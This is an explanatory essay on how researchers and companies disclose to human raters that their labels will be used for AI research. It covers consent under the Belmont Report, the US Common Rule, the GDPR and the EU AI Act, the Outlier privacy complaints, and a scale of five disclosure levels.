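# Telling human raters that their data will be used for AI research: consent, disclosure and recruitment

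## Raters, labels and the meaning of informed consent

AI researchers depend on people for much of the data they use to build and test their systems. Some of these people read two chatbot answers and pick the better one. Others mark comments as abusive or harmless, play games for small sums of money, or record their voices and faces. A *rater* is anyone who supplies judgements, labels or choices for an AI dataset, whether as a paid worker, student, employee or volunteer. A *label* is one recorded judgement, such as which of two answers is better. A *recording* is any audio, video, image or screen capture of a rater that researchers collect as data.

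McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to analyze the proceedings of two large AI conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, from 2021 to 2023, and found that roughly 9% of the papers collected original data from people. Companies work on a larger scale. OpenAI had thousands of contractors improving its models in September 2026, as Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Raters can still come from a narrow pool. According to the survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Anthropic's researchers hired only people in the United States for one influential set of labels from 2022, mostly through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About 68% of those raters were white, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's education.

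Researchers in medicine and psychology have long asked what they must explain to participants and when they must ask permission. Their answers don't fit raters neatly, because raters are partly research participants and partly workers.

### The path of one label

An invented but ordinary case illustrates the steps. A laboratory has revised its chatbot and wants to know whether the new version explains things better than the old one. It plans to collect pairwise judgements, in which raters choose between two answers to the same question, from 200 online workers, 20 students and 10 of its own staff. Some raters will also record spoken explanations of their choices. If the labels are good, the team would like to train the next version on them and publish the dataset.

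Before raters are involved, the research team decides what "better" means, which questions to include and what it will do with the result. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) divides the work on an AI system into problem formulation, dataset, model design, training, evaluation, and use and monitoring. It advises teams to write down the intended use, and the uses they would consider harmful, during problem formulation. Raters usually join at the dataset stage and know only what the team tells them about the earlier decisions.

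The team usually reaches raters through a platform, and sometimes through a chain of suppliers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models says that the company engages workers through "data work platforms" to choose between outputs, evaluate safety and deliberately attack the models. Its standards for these workers' wellbeing are in procurement contracts, which raters have no obvious way to read. SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, counted at least 30 suppliers of human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. It used only public information, so the true number is probably higher. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews, describes these layers of intermediaries from the workers' side, along with non-disclosure agreements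 that discourage workers from speaking about their jobs.

Suppose the invented laboratory recruits its 200 workers directly instead of through suppliers. According to the University of Waterloo's *Use of crowdsourcing services and other online panels*, workers browsing Mechanical Turk see who posted each task, its title, the reward and the time left to take it. If the task is a university study, clicking on it opens a letter about the research and a choice to agree or decline. Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, has a separate group of "AI taskers" who have passed a test. Prolific's *AI taskers* explains that studies for this group are labelled on the dashboard and that members may ignore them.

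For researchers, Prolific's *Participants skilled at AI tasks* lists training data creation, content evaluation and benchmark dataset creation as separate kinds of work. Workers see only from the dashboard label that a study involves AI, so the study's description has to explain which kind. The ethics board, which reviews research with people before it starts, may not know the first words a worker reads. The University of Pittsburgh warns its researchers that some platforms do not or cannot provide the exact "teaser ads" in advance.

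Raters who compare two answers to a question usually aren't shown which models wrote them, because a rater who recognised a famous model might favour it. Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, reveals the names only after the vote and leaves votes cast after that out of its rankings, according to its *FAQ*. Under a policy updated in April 2026, Arena runs models that are not yet public under an anonymous label until they have enough votes for a stable rating, at least 1,000, or until their makers withdraw them. It then sends the results privately to the makers. A platform can hide a model's name during the vote and still disclose what the vote is for, and Arena's public FAQ explains in some detail how it uses votes.

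When a rater chooses between two answers, the team records the question, both answers, the choice and often the rater's platform ID. The rater never sees this record and cannot tell whether the team kept it, discarded it as careless or averaged it with other people's.

What happens next depends on a small piece of mathematics. Arena turns votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength $s$ and sets the chance that A beats B at

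$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{s_A}}{e^{s_A} + e^{s_B}}.$$

If A's strength $s$ is 1 higher than B's, A should win about 73% of the time. In a ranking, each chatbot has one $s$, and a computer finds the values that best fit all the votes. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the same formula, but $s$ is the score a second neural network gives to a single answer. Developers fit that network to the raters' choices and then adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. The row in the table can be identical in both cases, and a rater cannot tell from the screen whether a click will be used to rank chatbots or to train one.

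The last step is release, after which the laboratory can predict little better than the rater how the data will be used. In July 2023 LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, published a collection of votes and conversations. It hoped that others would use the data to study what people ask chatbots, train better models with RLHF, improve evaluation methods and design content filters. It made those users responsible for handling the data appropriately.

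### Four uses of the same answers

The path contains four different uses, and they ask different things of a rater.

When researchers study the raters themselves, the findings are about people. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) drew on interviews to describe how workers in Kenyan and Nigerian small businesses use AI for their clients. The hypothetical laboratory would be doing similar research if it studied whether students and online workers prefer different explanations.

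When raters' labels are used to train a model, their judgement helps shape a product that may compete with them. In the union's survey, 52% of respondents believed they were training AI to replace other workers' jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. The sample is small and the union has a stake in the result, so the figures are better evidence that the worry exists than of how common it is.

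A label used to evaluate a model helps someone decide which version is better but doesn't itself change either one. This sounds more innocuous, though a developer may use the result to decide what to release.

*Releasing a dataset.* Strangers can then do any of the other three, along with things nobody had in mind at the time.

A laboratory usually has one good chance to explain to its raters how it will use their data, at the start, though it could in principle write to them about each new use. Waterloo's guidance tells researchers not to contact workers outside the platform and to replace worker IDs with codes as soon as possible, which protects privacy but makes it harder to find the same people later. The *notice*, the text that tells raters how their data will be used, may therefore have to cover several uses, including some that the team only hopes for. Omitting a use can prevent the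 team from pursuing it later. Smith and colleagues hold that material derived from data accessed for research should stay in research, which would rule out quietly moving the invented laboratory's labels into a commercial training run.

### Disclosure, consent and contract

*Disclosure* means telling raters that their data will be used for AI research and how. *Informed consent* is a voluntary agreement to take part, made after understanding the facts relevant to that choice. A *work contract* is an agreement to do a task for pay on stated terms. On a platform, all three can happen within a few seconds, which is probably why people confuse them.

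*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) recruited participants through the freelance marketplace Upwork and treated accepting the job as both contract and consent. The job offer described the task and the data to be collected, and included a participation agreement that the organisation uses for all its annotation projects on Upwork. The information was available and people could turn the job down, but accepting a job is weak evidence that someone read the attached agreement, let alone understood it.

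Staff can be under contract and told how their data will be used without being asked for consent. For *PRISM* (2026), a paper on recovering a language model's instructions from its internal activity, members of a related laboratory labelled model outputs as part of their regular duties, in time set aside for it. The researchers told them that the labels would calibrate a scoring guide and an automated judge. Their account of recruitment and consent mentions no separate agreement to take part. Assigning work and explaining its purpose without asking for consent may be quite reasonable when the task is low-risk and part of someone's ordinary job.

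People can also know how their data is used and still object. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), an interview study, describes "reluctant data contributors", who would withdraw their data from AI training if they had the information and the chance. One interviewee, a volunteer in an online community, knew how AI developers used the community's data and objected. Another felt well informed when she consented, but later found that she could not withdraw her consent in some contexts.

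A worker can have a contract without disclosure, for example by agreeing to "compare short texts" for an unnamed client. People can also give informed consent without owing the researchers any work, as the interviewees for *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* did. They consented in writing and aloud, and could skip any question or stop.

Contractors and research participants also face different consequences when they don't do the task properly. Cox reported that some of OpenAI's contractors lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Under Waterloo's rules, a research participant who gives careless answers or stops halfway still receives the promised payment, although the researchers may drop the poor data.

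Consent requires more than disclosure. The Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of research ethics by a US national commission, divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness (Department of Health and Human Services, *Read the Belmont Report*). Raters may not understand a notice that is long, confusing or rushed, and their consent may not be voluntary if the person asking is their manager. The information also has to include the risks. *Locating Risk* (2025), which studied people who design tasks involving potentially harmful content, found that crowdworkers are still told about risks to their wellbeing only on an ad hoc basis.

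The commission suggested a "reasonable volunteer" standard for how much information to give people. They should be told enough to decide whether to help, knowing that the procedure is not needed for their own care and is perhaps not fully understood. The commission accepted that researchers must sometimes hold back part of a study's purpose. This matters for AI data because people can behave differently when they know they are training an AI.

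### The Belmont principles and the ethics board

The Belmont Report followed a series of abuses in research. In one of them, the Tuskegee study, researchers observed untreated syphilis in poor Black men and kept effective treatment from them long after it had become generally available. The report's three principles are still the basis of HHS rules on research with people.

- **Respect for persons:** treat people as capable of making their own decisions, and protect those who are less able to.
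- **Beneficence:** do no harm, and make the possible benefits as large and the possible harms as small as you can.
- **Justice:** share the burdens and benefits of research fairly, and do not choose people simply because they are easy to reach or to pressure.

All three Belmont principles apply to raters, sometimes uncomfortably. McKee points out that many people may not want to support the development of new AI systems, so respect for persons includes telling raters that their work would do so. He also asks when it is ethical to recruit people to train models that will replace them. As far as I can tell from their wording alone, the principles do not settle that question, because the harm would come from the finished product and might fall on people who never took part.

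An *ethics board* applies the principles to a particular study before it starts. In the United States this is usually an institutional review board (IRB), and in Britain it is a research ethics committee. The board reviews the researchers' design and considers whether the benefits justify the risks, whether a different method would reduce the risks, and whether the study needs people at all. It also checks that the consent materials describe the risks and that the researchers have a reason for choosing these participants. For the invented laboratory's plan, a board might ask why the study needs students, whether any of the chatbot answers are disturbing, and who will listen to the recordings.

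McKee recommends that boards combine scientists, community representatives and people who know research ethics, none with a stake in the results. Companies have set up their own boards, including Microsoft Research in 2013 and Google DeepMind, where McKee works, in 2019. The Microsoft board approved the interviews in Kenya and Nigeria. A company board may know the technology better than a university board does, but its members review work their employer hopes to gain from, so its independence is harder to establish. Critics of university boards complain that American IRBs attend more to procedure than to ethical substance.

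Among the papers with human data in McKee's sample, 25.8% reported independent ethical review and 17.5% reported consent. Review was reported in 53.6% of the NeurIPS papers and 9.9% of the AAAI papers. These figures stop at 2023 and count only what researchers wrote down, and some teams surely obtained consent without mentioning it.

One reason may be that many researchers do not think of raters as research participants. The Association for Computational Linguistics, a professional body for language technology, separates "human annotators" from "human subjects" in its checklist for authors. McKee would count crowdworkers as participants, because that would give them protection and oversight they otherwise lack. The invented laboratory's raters could fit both categories, since a click on the better answer is mainly information about a chatbot, while a recording of someone explaining the choice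 is also information about the person.

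## Working out which consent rules apply

Under US research rules, the consent requirements depend largely on whether the information is about the rater or about the chatbot. European data protection law is broader and covers almost any record that someone can link to an identifiable person. A laboratory may have to comply with both, and approval from an ethics board doesn't establish that a study complies with privacy law. It still makes sense to start with the board, because a university team usually can't begin without its decision.

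### Is the rater a human subject?

The Common Rule (45 CFR 46) is the US federal regulation on research with people. HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) contains the version that took effect that year. The government website eCFR tracks changes to federal regulations, and its page *Protection of Human Subjects* still listed the same main sections in June 2026. Most of the rule's requirements apply only if a project is research and has human subjects.

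*Research* means a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The definition covers testing and evaluation, so a team can't avoid it by calling a study an evaluation. It excludes work that isn't designed to produce such knowledge. A laboratory that compares two versions of its chatbot is probably doing research if it designs the comparison to learn what makes explanations clear, but probably not if it only wants to choose which version to release.

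A *human subject* is a living individual about whom an investigator doing research either

- obtains information "through intervention or interaction with the individual", and uses, studies or analyses it; or
- obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates identifiable private information.

Interaction includes any communication between the investigator and the person, so collecting answers through a platform presumably counts. An intervention changes the person or their surroundings for research, for example by showing half the raters a different notice. Private information includes information that people gave for a particular purpose and reasonably expect not to be made public, such as medical records. The information is identifiable if the investigator knows, or can readily find out, whose it is.

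If researchers obtain information by interacting with raters and then analyse it, the raters can be human subjects even if their worker IDs are deleted and nobody knows their names. The information must be about the raters, but the regulation doesn't define "about".

### Information about workers and information from them

Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) centre their analysis on that word in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*. They wrote it because researchers and universities were giving contradictory answers, or none. They cite Shmueli and colleagues, who found that only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers from three leading language-technology conferences between 2015 and 2020 mentioned that an IRB had reviewed the work or found it exempt.

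Kaushik and colleagues sort crowdwork by how researchers get the information and what they do with it:

| | Researchers study or analyse the information | Researchers use the information |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention** | A randomised experiment on better ways to organise crowdwork | Training a model on data from a game-like task |
| **Interaction** | Analysing survey answers from Mechanical Turk | Training a model on labels from a crowd |

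The randomised experiment is the clearest case of research with human subjects. In one of Kaushik's earlier experiments, some workers read a passage and wrote five questions about it for $0.15 each. Others did the same task with the same passages, but earned an extra $0.15 for each question that fooled an existing AI model. The researchers compared the two sets of questions to see how the set-up affected what people wrote, then trained models on both. Their goal was a better way to build datasets, but the workers were human subjects because the researchers analysed their behaviour.

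Training a model on the results doesn't change this. Two teams that trained models were also plainly studying people. Hayati and colleagues paired workers, had one recommend a film to the other, studied which ways of talking succeeded, and then trained a dialogue system. Pérez-Rosas and a co-author asked each worker for seven truths and seven plausible lies, analysed how deception varied with age and gender, and trained classifiers to predict all three.

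Most labelling looks different because the labels aren't about the workers who supply them. Hovy and colleagues, for example, hired crowdworkers to mark parts of speech and trained models on the labels. A label such as "noun" describes a word. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that people doing this kind of task are extra labour for the research team, even though interacting with people and using what they supply sounds like the definition of research on human subjects.

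Their argument has two steps. The first is that how we classify a task should depend on the task, whoever performs it. Researchers often label data themselves. Zaidan and colleagues marked the passages of text that justified a label, while DeYoung and colleagues paid crowdworkers to do the same job. So either the researcher and the crowdworker are both human subjects or neither is. The second step is that neither is. Researchers who label their own data aren't experimenting on themselves, and their labels help to build a research tool without being evidence about the labeller. It would be absurd to treat anyone who supplies useful information as a subject, because every member of a biology team would then be a subject of the team's own research.

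This is convincing for part-of-speech labels, where there is usually a correct answer and the labeller's personality can at most introduce errors, but less so for preferences. When a rater picks the explanation she finds clearer, the label partly describes her. The Bradley–Terry model combines such labels into a score for each chatbot, and a team that stops there can reasonably say that it studied chatbots. A team that goes on to compare students with online workers, or to ask which raters keep disagreeing with the majority, is also studying the raters, possibly with the same data.

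If labelling is ordinary work, then employment law, rather than research ethics, should arguably protect the people who do it. Kaushik and colleagues largely agree. They would rely on the rules on employment, workplace safety and labour practices to protect workers who aren't research subjects, and they warn ethics boards against automatically classing all crowdworkers as subjects. Shmueli and colleagues suggest the opposite, as does McKee. The symmetry argument concerns the task, but the two people doing it may be in very unequal situations. A researcher labelling her own data knows what it is for and will share the credit, whereas a freelancer on a platform may not know its purpose and may lack an employee's rights. This inequality doesn't rebut the reading of the regulation, because the definition of a human subject doesn't depend on bargaining power. But when a board decides that raters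 are "not human subjects", it can leave them with very little protection.

Boards interpret the definition of human-subjects research differently. Kaushik and colleagues quote guidance from Whittier College, under which interviews about things, products or policies, such as asking students about cafeteria menus, may fall outside it. Under Loyola University's guidance, a project is human-subjects research if the researchers will publish the data and they interact with participants through surveys, interviews, assessments or observation. The invented laboratory's comparison of chatbot answers would probably not count at Whittier, because it asks raters about a product, but it probably would at Loyola. A team should get its own board's answer in writing before collecting anything.

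### The gap between collecting and analysing

AI researchers often collect data before they know what questions they will ask, and often publish it for others to use. Kaushik and colleagues found that this creates a loophole in IRB review. For example, Williams and colleagues collected a large dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another, trained a model on it and released it with coded worker identifiers. Because they analysed the language and not the workers, they may not have needed IRB review.

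Geva and colleagues later analysed the workers behind datasets of this kind. They found that models trained on one group's writing did not carry over well to another group's, and they trained models to guess which worker had written a given text. They may not have needed review either, because they never interacted with the workers and used only anonymised data. If the original collectors had done the same analysis, they would have needed review, and a board would have examined how they treated the workers as well as what they asked.

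The missing oversight matters more when the task is unpleasant. Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies, and drew up a taxonomy of offensive language to classify what people wrote. Although the provocations are about the chatbot's weaknesses, a later researcher could use the data to infer which workers tend to use a particular kind of offensive language, or are good at it.

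A less scrupulous team could exploit the gap by collecting information both about workers and from them. Its first study would analyse only the information from workers. The team would then strip out the identities and analyse the information about workers in a second study with no live participants. The workers would go through exactly what they would have in a single reviewed study.

Kaushik and colleagues want the Office for Human Research Protections, the HHS office that oversees the rule, to add "releases" to the definition, so that it covers an investigator who obtains information through interaction and "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" it. The investigator would then need approval at the collection stage, even for an anonymised release, if others could use the data to ask questions about the workers. In a shorter version of their paper in the magazine *ACM Queue*, Kaushik, Lipton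 and London add that later studies of the anonymised data would not count as human-subjects research unless they aimed to re-identify people. The change wouldn't cover a team that splits its own project and releases nothing. For such cases, they propose that boards review a "portfolio" of linked studies together, with researchers listing in advance the questions they might want to ask.

The amendment would put review at the only stage where someone can still change what raters hear or how the team treats them. It would also require many more approvals. Almost any dataset with worker codes lets outsiders study the workers, so a good deal of what Kaushik and colleagues call research labour would need approval simply because the team published its data in a useful form. Teams can get much of the benefit without waiting for the law to change. The invented laboratory could tell its board that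 it hopes to publish the labels, and that it or others may study disagreement among raters.

### Does an exemption apply?

Many projects with human subjects are *exempt* from most of the Common Rule's requirements, including those for what a consent form must contain. Two of the exemptions in section 46.104(d) are the most likely to apply to research with raters.

The survey exemption covers research in which the only interactions are educational tests, surveys, interviews or observation of public behaviour, including audio and video recording. The project must also meet at least one of these conditions:

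- the investigators record the information in a way that prevents anyone from readily identifying the people;
- disclosure outside the research would not reasonably expose people to legal liability or damage their finances, job prospects, education or reputation; or
- people are identifiable, but an IRB carries out a *limited review* and finds the protections for privacy and confidentiality adequate.

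The exemption for *benign behavioural interventions* has the same three conditions and some further ones. The participants must be adults who agree in advance to the intervention and the collection of their data. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm, and the investigator must have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. The regulation's examples are playing an online game, solving puzzles amid noise and deciding how to share a small sum of cash. The last closely resembles the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes a split of money and the other either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. According to SACHRP's *Attachment B* (2017), a recommendation by HHS's advisory committee on research protections, the exemption is for research where IRB review would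 probably add little protection.

Asking raters to choose the clearer of two answers looks like a survey, while randomly assigning them to different instructions looks more like a benign intervention. Recordings of raters explaining their choices can be exempt too, even though a voice may identify the speaker, because revealing which account of photosynthesis someone found clearer is unlikely to damage their reputation. Paying people to coax abuse out of a chatbot is harder to fit into these exemptions, because the investigators have every reason to expect that some will find it offensive, and a leaked recording could be embarrassing.

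A participant's age can also rule out an exemption. Under the regulation's extra protections for children, investigators can't use the behavioural exemption, and can use the survey exemption only for educational tests or for observing public behaviour without taking part in it. A team that recruits undergraduates might easily include a 17-year-old.

Researchers whose project is exempt must still keep to the conditions that made it exempt, so a team that promised to record answers without identities can't later keep the worker IDs. In a benign intervention, researchers need participants' agreement beforehand, and they lose the exemption if they mislead people about the purpose, unless participants have agreed in advance to be misled or kept unaware. These conditions require less than the full consent process, but people who agree to an intervention have to know roughly what it is.

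Kaushik and colleagues argue that researchers can never declare their own work exempt, because the regulation gives that decision to an IRB. The text they cite, section 46.109(a), doesn't quite establish this. It gives IRBs authority over exempt research that requires limited review, but doesn't specify who decides whether other research is exempt. Universities can still require someone other than the researcher to decide, so a researcher who skips that step may break university policy even if the project would have qualified for exemption.

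Even in a full review, an IRB weighing a study's risks is supposed to leave aside the possible long-term effects of applying its findings, such as changes in public policy. On a natural reading, that excludes the worry many data workers expressed in the union's survey, that they are training their own replacements. A board following this rule could approve a project without discussing the use that raters would most want to hear about.

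### Who falls outside the rule?

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates. A company that pays for its own labelling, whether in-house or through a supplier, usually has no obligations under it. Most of the commercial preference data behind today's chatbots was probably collected this way. These companies may still choose to set up their own ethics boards.

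Privately funded research may still have to follow the federal standards. Institutions doing federally supported research give the government a written *assurance* that they will comply, and HHS advises researchers to check its terms to find out which activities it covers. University policy may also apply the same standards to all of a university's research. If the invented laboratory is a company but recruits its 20 students through a professor who helps design the study, the professor's university may well want to review it. State laws can cover more research than the Common Rule, which doesn't override them. Maryland, for example, applies the federal standards to research with people in the state regardless of who funds it.

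### Does data protection law apply whatever the board decides?

The Common Rule also does not affect foreign law. The main law in the EU is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An American board's finding that a project is exempt, or has no human subjects, has no effect under the GDPR. The regulation covers organisations established in the EU, and organisations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there.

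The GDPR applies to *personal data*, which is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A label stored next to a platform ID is therefore personal data for a team that can trace the ID to a worker. Replacing the ID with a code doesn't change this while the team holds the key. The distinction between information about raters and information from them excludes much less data from the rules under the GDPR than under American law. In the *Nowak* case of 2017, the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on an exam script relate to the candidate, and accepted that they relate to the examiner as well. A rater's verdict on a chatbot's answer is much like an examiner's comment, although it assesses a machine rather than a person.

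In 2025, the same court ruled on coded opinions in *EDPS v SRB*, a case under the parallel rules for EU institutions. It held that an opinion is closely linked to the person who expresses it, but that coded data need not be personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. The body collecting the data must still judge its duty to inform people from its own position at the time of collection. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that holds the key to its worker codes should tell raters who will receive their labels, even if the recipients get the codes without the key.

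Labels stop being personal data once nobody can reasonably connect them to a person. This may be fairly easy for clicks alone, because the team can delete the key and drop the codes. Free text is harder to anonymize, since Geva and colleagues were able to train models to guess which worker had written something. Voice recordings are harder still.

An organisation that collects personal data directly from people must tell them, at the time, who it is, what it will use the data for and on what legal basis. It must also name the recipients or the kinds of recipient, say how long it will store the data or how it will decide that, and explain people's rights. If it later wants to use the data for a different purpose, it must tell them first. An organisation that gets the data from someone else, such as a labelling supplier, generally has to inform people within a month, though there are exceptions,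 including when this would take disproportionate effort. The purposes must be specific and explicit, so "improving our services" would be a poor description of training a model to score chatbot answers.

These duties apply whichever legal basis the organisation chooses, so a rater covered by the GDPR is entitled to know what their data will be used for even when the organisation doesn't need their consent.

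### Choosing a legal basis

Under the GDPR, organisations need one of six legal bases to process personal data: consent, a contract, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. The regulation lists the six without ranking them, although many people assume that consent is the proper basis and the rest are workarounds. CIPL (2024), a privacy policy group that speaks for industry, welcomed the European Data Protection Board's view that legitimate interests stand on an equal footing with the other five. The group has an obvious interest in that view, but the view follows from the GDPR's text.

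Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and people must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it. This is a demanding standard for a labelling project, because if a rater withdraws after a model has been trained, the team may have no legal basis for continuing to use that rater's identifiable data. Consent is also doubtful when the person asking for it has power over the rater, as an employer does.

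A contract can cover the data processing needed to assign tasks and pay people. It is a weaker basis for research on the workers, because the job doesn't require that research. Public universities may be able to rely on their public task. Companies often rely on legitimate interests, which requires three things: the interest must be lawful, real and clearly stated; the processing must be necessary for it; and the interests or rights of the people concerned must not override it. Companies should assess and document all three before they start, and people have a right to object to the processing.

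A university can ask raters to consent to a study, as research ethics requires, while using its public task as the legal basis for processing their data under the GDPR. The notice should then make clear which kind of consent the university is requesting. Otherwise, raters may think the university must erase all their data if they withdraw from the study, when erasure depends on the legal basis and on exceptions for research.

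### The complaints about Outlier

A current dispute shows how much data a platform can collect alongside raters' labels. On 27 October 2026 the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against the American company Scale AI, two in Austria and one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands. They concern Outlier, Scale's platform for people who write prompts and rank chatbot answers. noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) puts Outlier's workforce at more than 900,000 freelancers. No regulator has yet ruled on the complaints.

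noyb alleges three things: that third-party trackers ran while people worked, that workers had to go through intrusive identity checks, and that some never received an answer when they asked for their own data. Rijo (2026), in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*, reported that the alleged trackers included tools from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook. The Dutch complaint relies on a recording of one worker's network traffic on 22 May 2026. According to the French complaint, a tool called Fullstory logged cursor movements and keyboard input, as described in EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). The identity checks allegedly involved government documents and video of workers' faces.

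Scale rejects the allegations as "unfounded and inaccurate". It told Reuters that it discloses its practices and requires consent, and that it uses the tools to verify identity, prevent fraud, protect confidential projects and pay people accurately. It said a separate tool, which contributors opt into and switch on themselves, records time and screen activity on some projects.

*The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) compared this answer with Outlier's documents. Under the platform's notice on screen monitoring, dated 19 August 2026, monitored projects can capture the screen about once a minute, including other tabs and personal notifications. Scale states in the notice that its GDPR basis for this monitoring is legitimate interests, not consent. Contributors who refuse monitoring can't do paid sessions on projects that require it, but they can work on others.

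The two statements don't necessarily conflict. People can agree to monitoring in the everyday sense, by pressing a button, while the company relies on another legal basis. But a worker who hears that monitoring "requires consent" could easily assume she has the rights that come with GDPR consent. The screen notice doesn't resolve the complaint about trackers, which concerns different software. Separate EU rules generally require consent before a website uses trackers it doesn't strictly need, so legitimate interests may not be enough for those trackers.

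Scale has no EU base, as Rijo noted, so it can't deal with a single lead regulator as a company with a European headquarters could. The four countries' authorities can each act on their own and may reach different conclusions.

The complaints are mostly about data that never enters the labelled dataset. A notice could fully explain how a laboratory will use preference labels and still omit the cursor movements, screenshots and face checks. Scale says that it doesn't use contributors' personal information to train its customers' models, but even if that is true, it doesn't answer the questions about surveillance. A laboratory that hires raters through a platform should find out what the platform records and agree with it on which of them will tell the raters.

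### Is this a real-world test of a high-risk AI system?

The EU's AI Act has a separate consent rule for real-world tests of certain high-risk AI systems, though few labelling projects will involve such a test. A real-world test is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Article 60 lets companies run these tests before putting a system on the market, outside the supervised "sandboxes" that regulators set up. It covers the systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as software for ranking job applicants, grading students or assessing people's credit.

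The company needs a test plan approved by the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't reply within 30 days, the company can usually treat the plan as approved. The test can last up to six months and may be extended by six more. The company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions, so that nobody loses a job because of a faulty test.

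Article 61 of the EU AI Act requires informed consent from people who take part in a test. The company must first tell them the test's nature, aims, conditions and expected length, and any inconvenience it may cause them. It must also tell them that they can refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or being put at a disadvantage, and explain how to ask for the system's output to be reversed or ignored. It must give them the test's identification number and a contact, date and document their consent, and give them a copy. Law enforcement tests are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would prevent the test. This consent is separate from any consent under the GDPR, so one signature may not cover both.

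Trying out a hiring tool on real applicants is such a test, but rating two chatbot answers on a screen is not, even if the chatbot's maker later adapts it for hiring. The applicants are clearly subjects of the test. The recruiters who rate the tool's suggestions may be subjects too, or simply its users, so a cautious company would inform both applicants and recruiters.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Articles 60 and 61 apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as the National Law Review reported that month. Articles 60 and 61 are in a different chapter from those duties, so they appear to apply already. The Omnibus may also have changed the testing rules, so a company planning a test should check the amended text.

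### Four cases

Different consent rules apply to different parts of the invented laboratory's project. Suppose the laboratory is an American company that funds the work itself, hires some of its online workers in the EU, and has a professor helping to recruit the students. The Common Rule doesn't apply to the company, but it may apply to the professor. The 200 workers' clicks are mostly information about chatbots, while the spoken explanations and any comparison between students and workers are information about people. The simplest course is to give every rater the fullest notice that any of them is entitled to, because the team will merge the labels into one dataset anyway.

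| Case | Common Rule | GDPR | AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented laboratory compares two chatbots, records explanations, and hopes to train on the labels and publish them | Doesn't bind the company. The professor's university may require review; the study would probably be exempt if all the raters are adults | Applies if the laboratory has an EU office or monitors raters there | Don't apply | Ask the university's board; disclose training and publication to everyone; ask for consent to the recordings and the study of raters |
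| A federally funded US university and a Dutch partner have adults play the ultimatum game online and analyse their choices | Players are human subjects; probably exempt as a benign intervention | Applies to the Dutch partner, whatever the US board decides | Don't apply | Get players' agreement in advance; state the purpose and legal basis |
| A federally funded US team pays American adults to mark parts of speech, and releases the labels with worker codes | Not human subjects on Kaushik and colleagues' reading; some boards would disagree | Doesn't apply | Don't apply | Ask the board, and mention the release; disclose the use even if the board sees no human subjects |
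| A company tries out its new tool for ranking job applicants on real applicants in France, with private money | Doesn't apply | Applies | Apply, subject to the amended text | Get the test plan approved; obtain documented consent from applicants; give them a separate GDPR notice |

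## Deciding how much of the purpose to reveal

Consent and privacy rules leave a team much choice in how it describes its purpose. The team could introduce the same task with "We will use your answers for research" or "We will use your answers to train a chatbot that we sell", and a rater might accept one and refuse the other.

### Five levels of disclosure

The invented laboratory could describe its comparison of chatbot answers at five levels, each adding to the one before.

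| Level | Sample sentence | What the rater still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The task only | "Read two answers to each question and choose the clearer one." | Why anyone wants the choices |
| 2. Research | "We will use your choices for research." | Whether the research is about people, teaching or machines |
| 3. AI research | "We will use your choices for research on artificial intelligence." | Whether the choices will train a system, test one or show something about raters |
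| 4. The kind of system and its intended use | "We will use your choices to test a chatbot that answers general questions, and to train its next version." | Whose chatbot it is, and who else may get the data |
| 5. The client and foreseeable later uses | "The chatbot belongs to [company]. We also plan to publish the choices, and other people may train their own systems on them." | Uses that nobody has thought of yet |

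The term "AI research" covers all four uses that a label can have, so someone who is happy to help test chatbots but doesn't want to train one can't tell from it whether to take part. A company that only wants to improve a product shouldn't call the work research, since many people will picture a university.

Raters don't always learn these things in this order. Kirn Gill II, whom Communications Workers of America interviewed, works for the supplier Telus and knows he is comparing two versions of Google's search algorithm. Other raters know what kind of system they are working on but not who it is for.

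### The argument from autonomy

McKee's point about people who may not want to support new AI systems rests on the broader principle that people should be able to choose whether and how they engage with AI, in the laboratory as well as in everyday life. He therefore thinks that concealing the nature or goals of AI research conflicts with participants' autonomy, and that researchers need a convincing justification for doing so. He recommends disclosing "the intended uses of any system their data will help to develop", which is level 4 in the table.

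He adds that disclosure can benefit even raters who would never refuse. Many participants take pride in contributing to research, and they can find more meaning in the work if they know what it is for.

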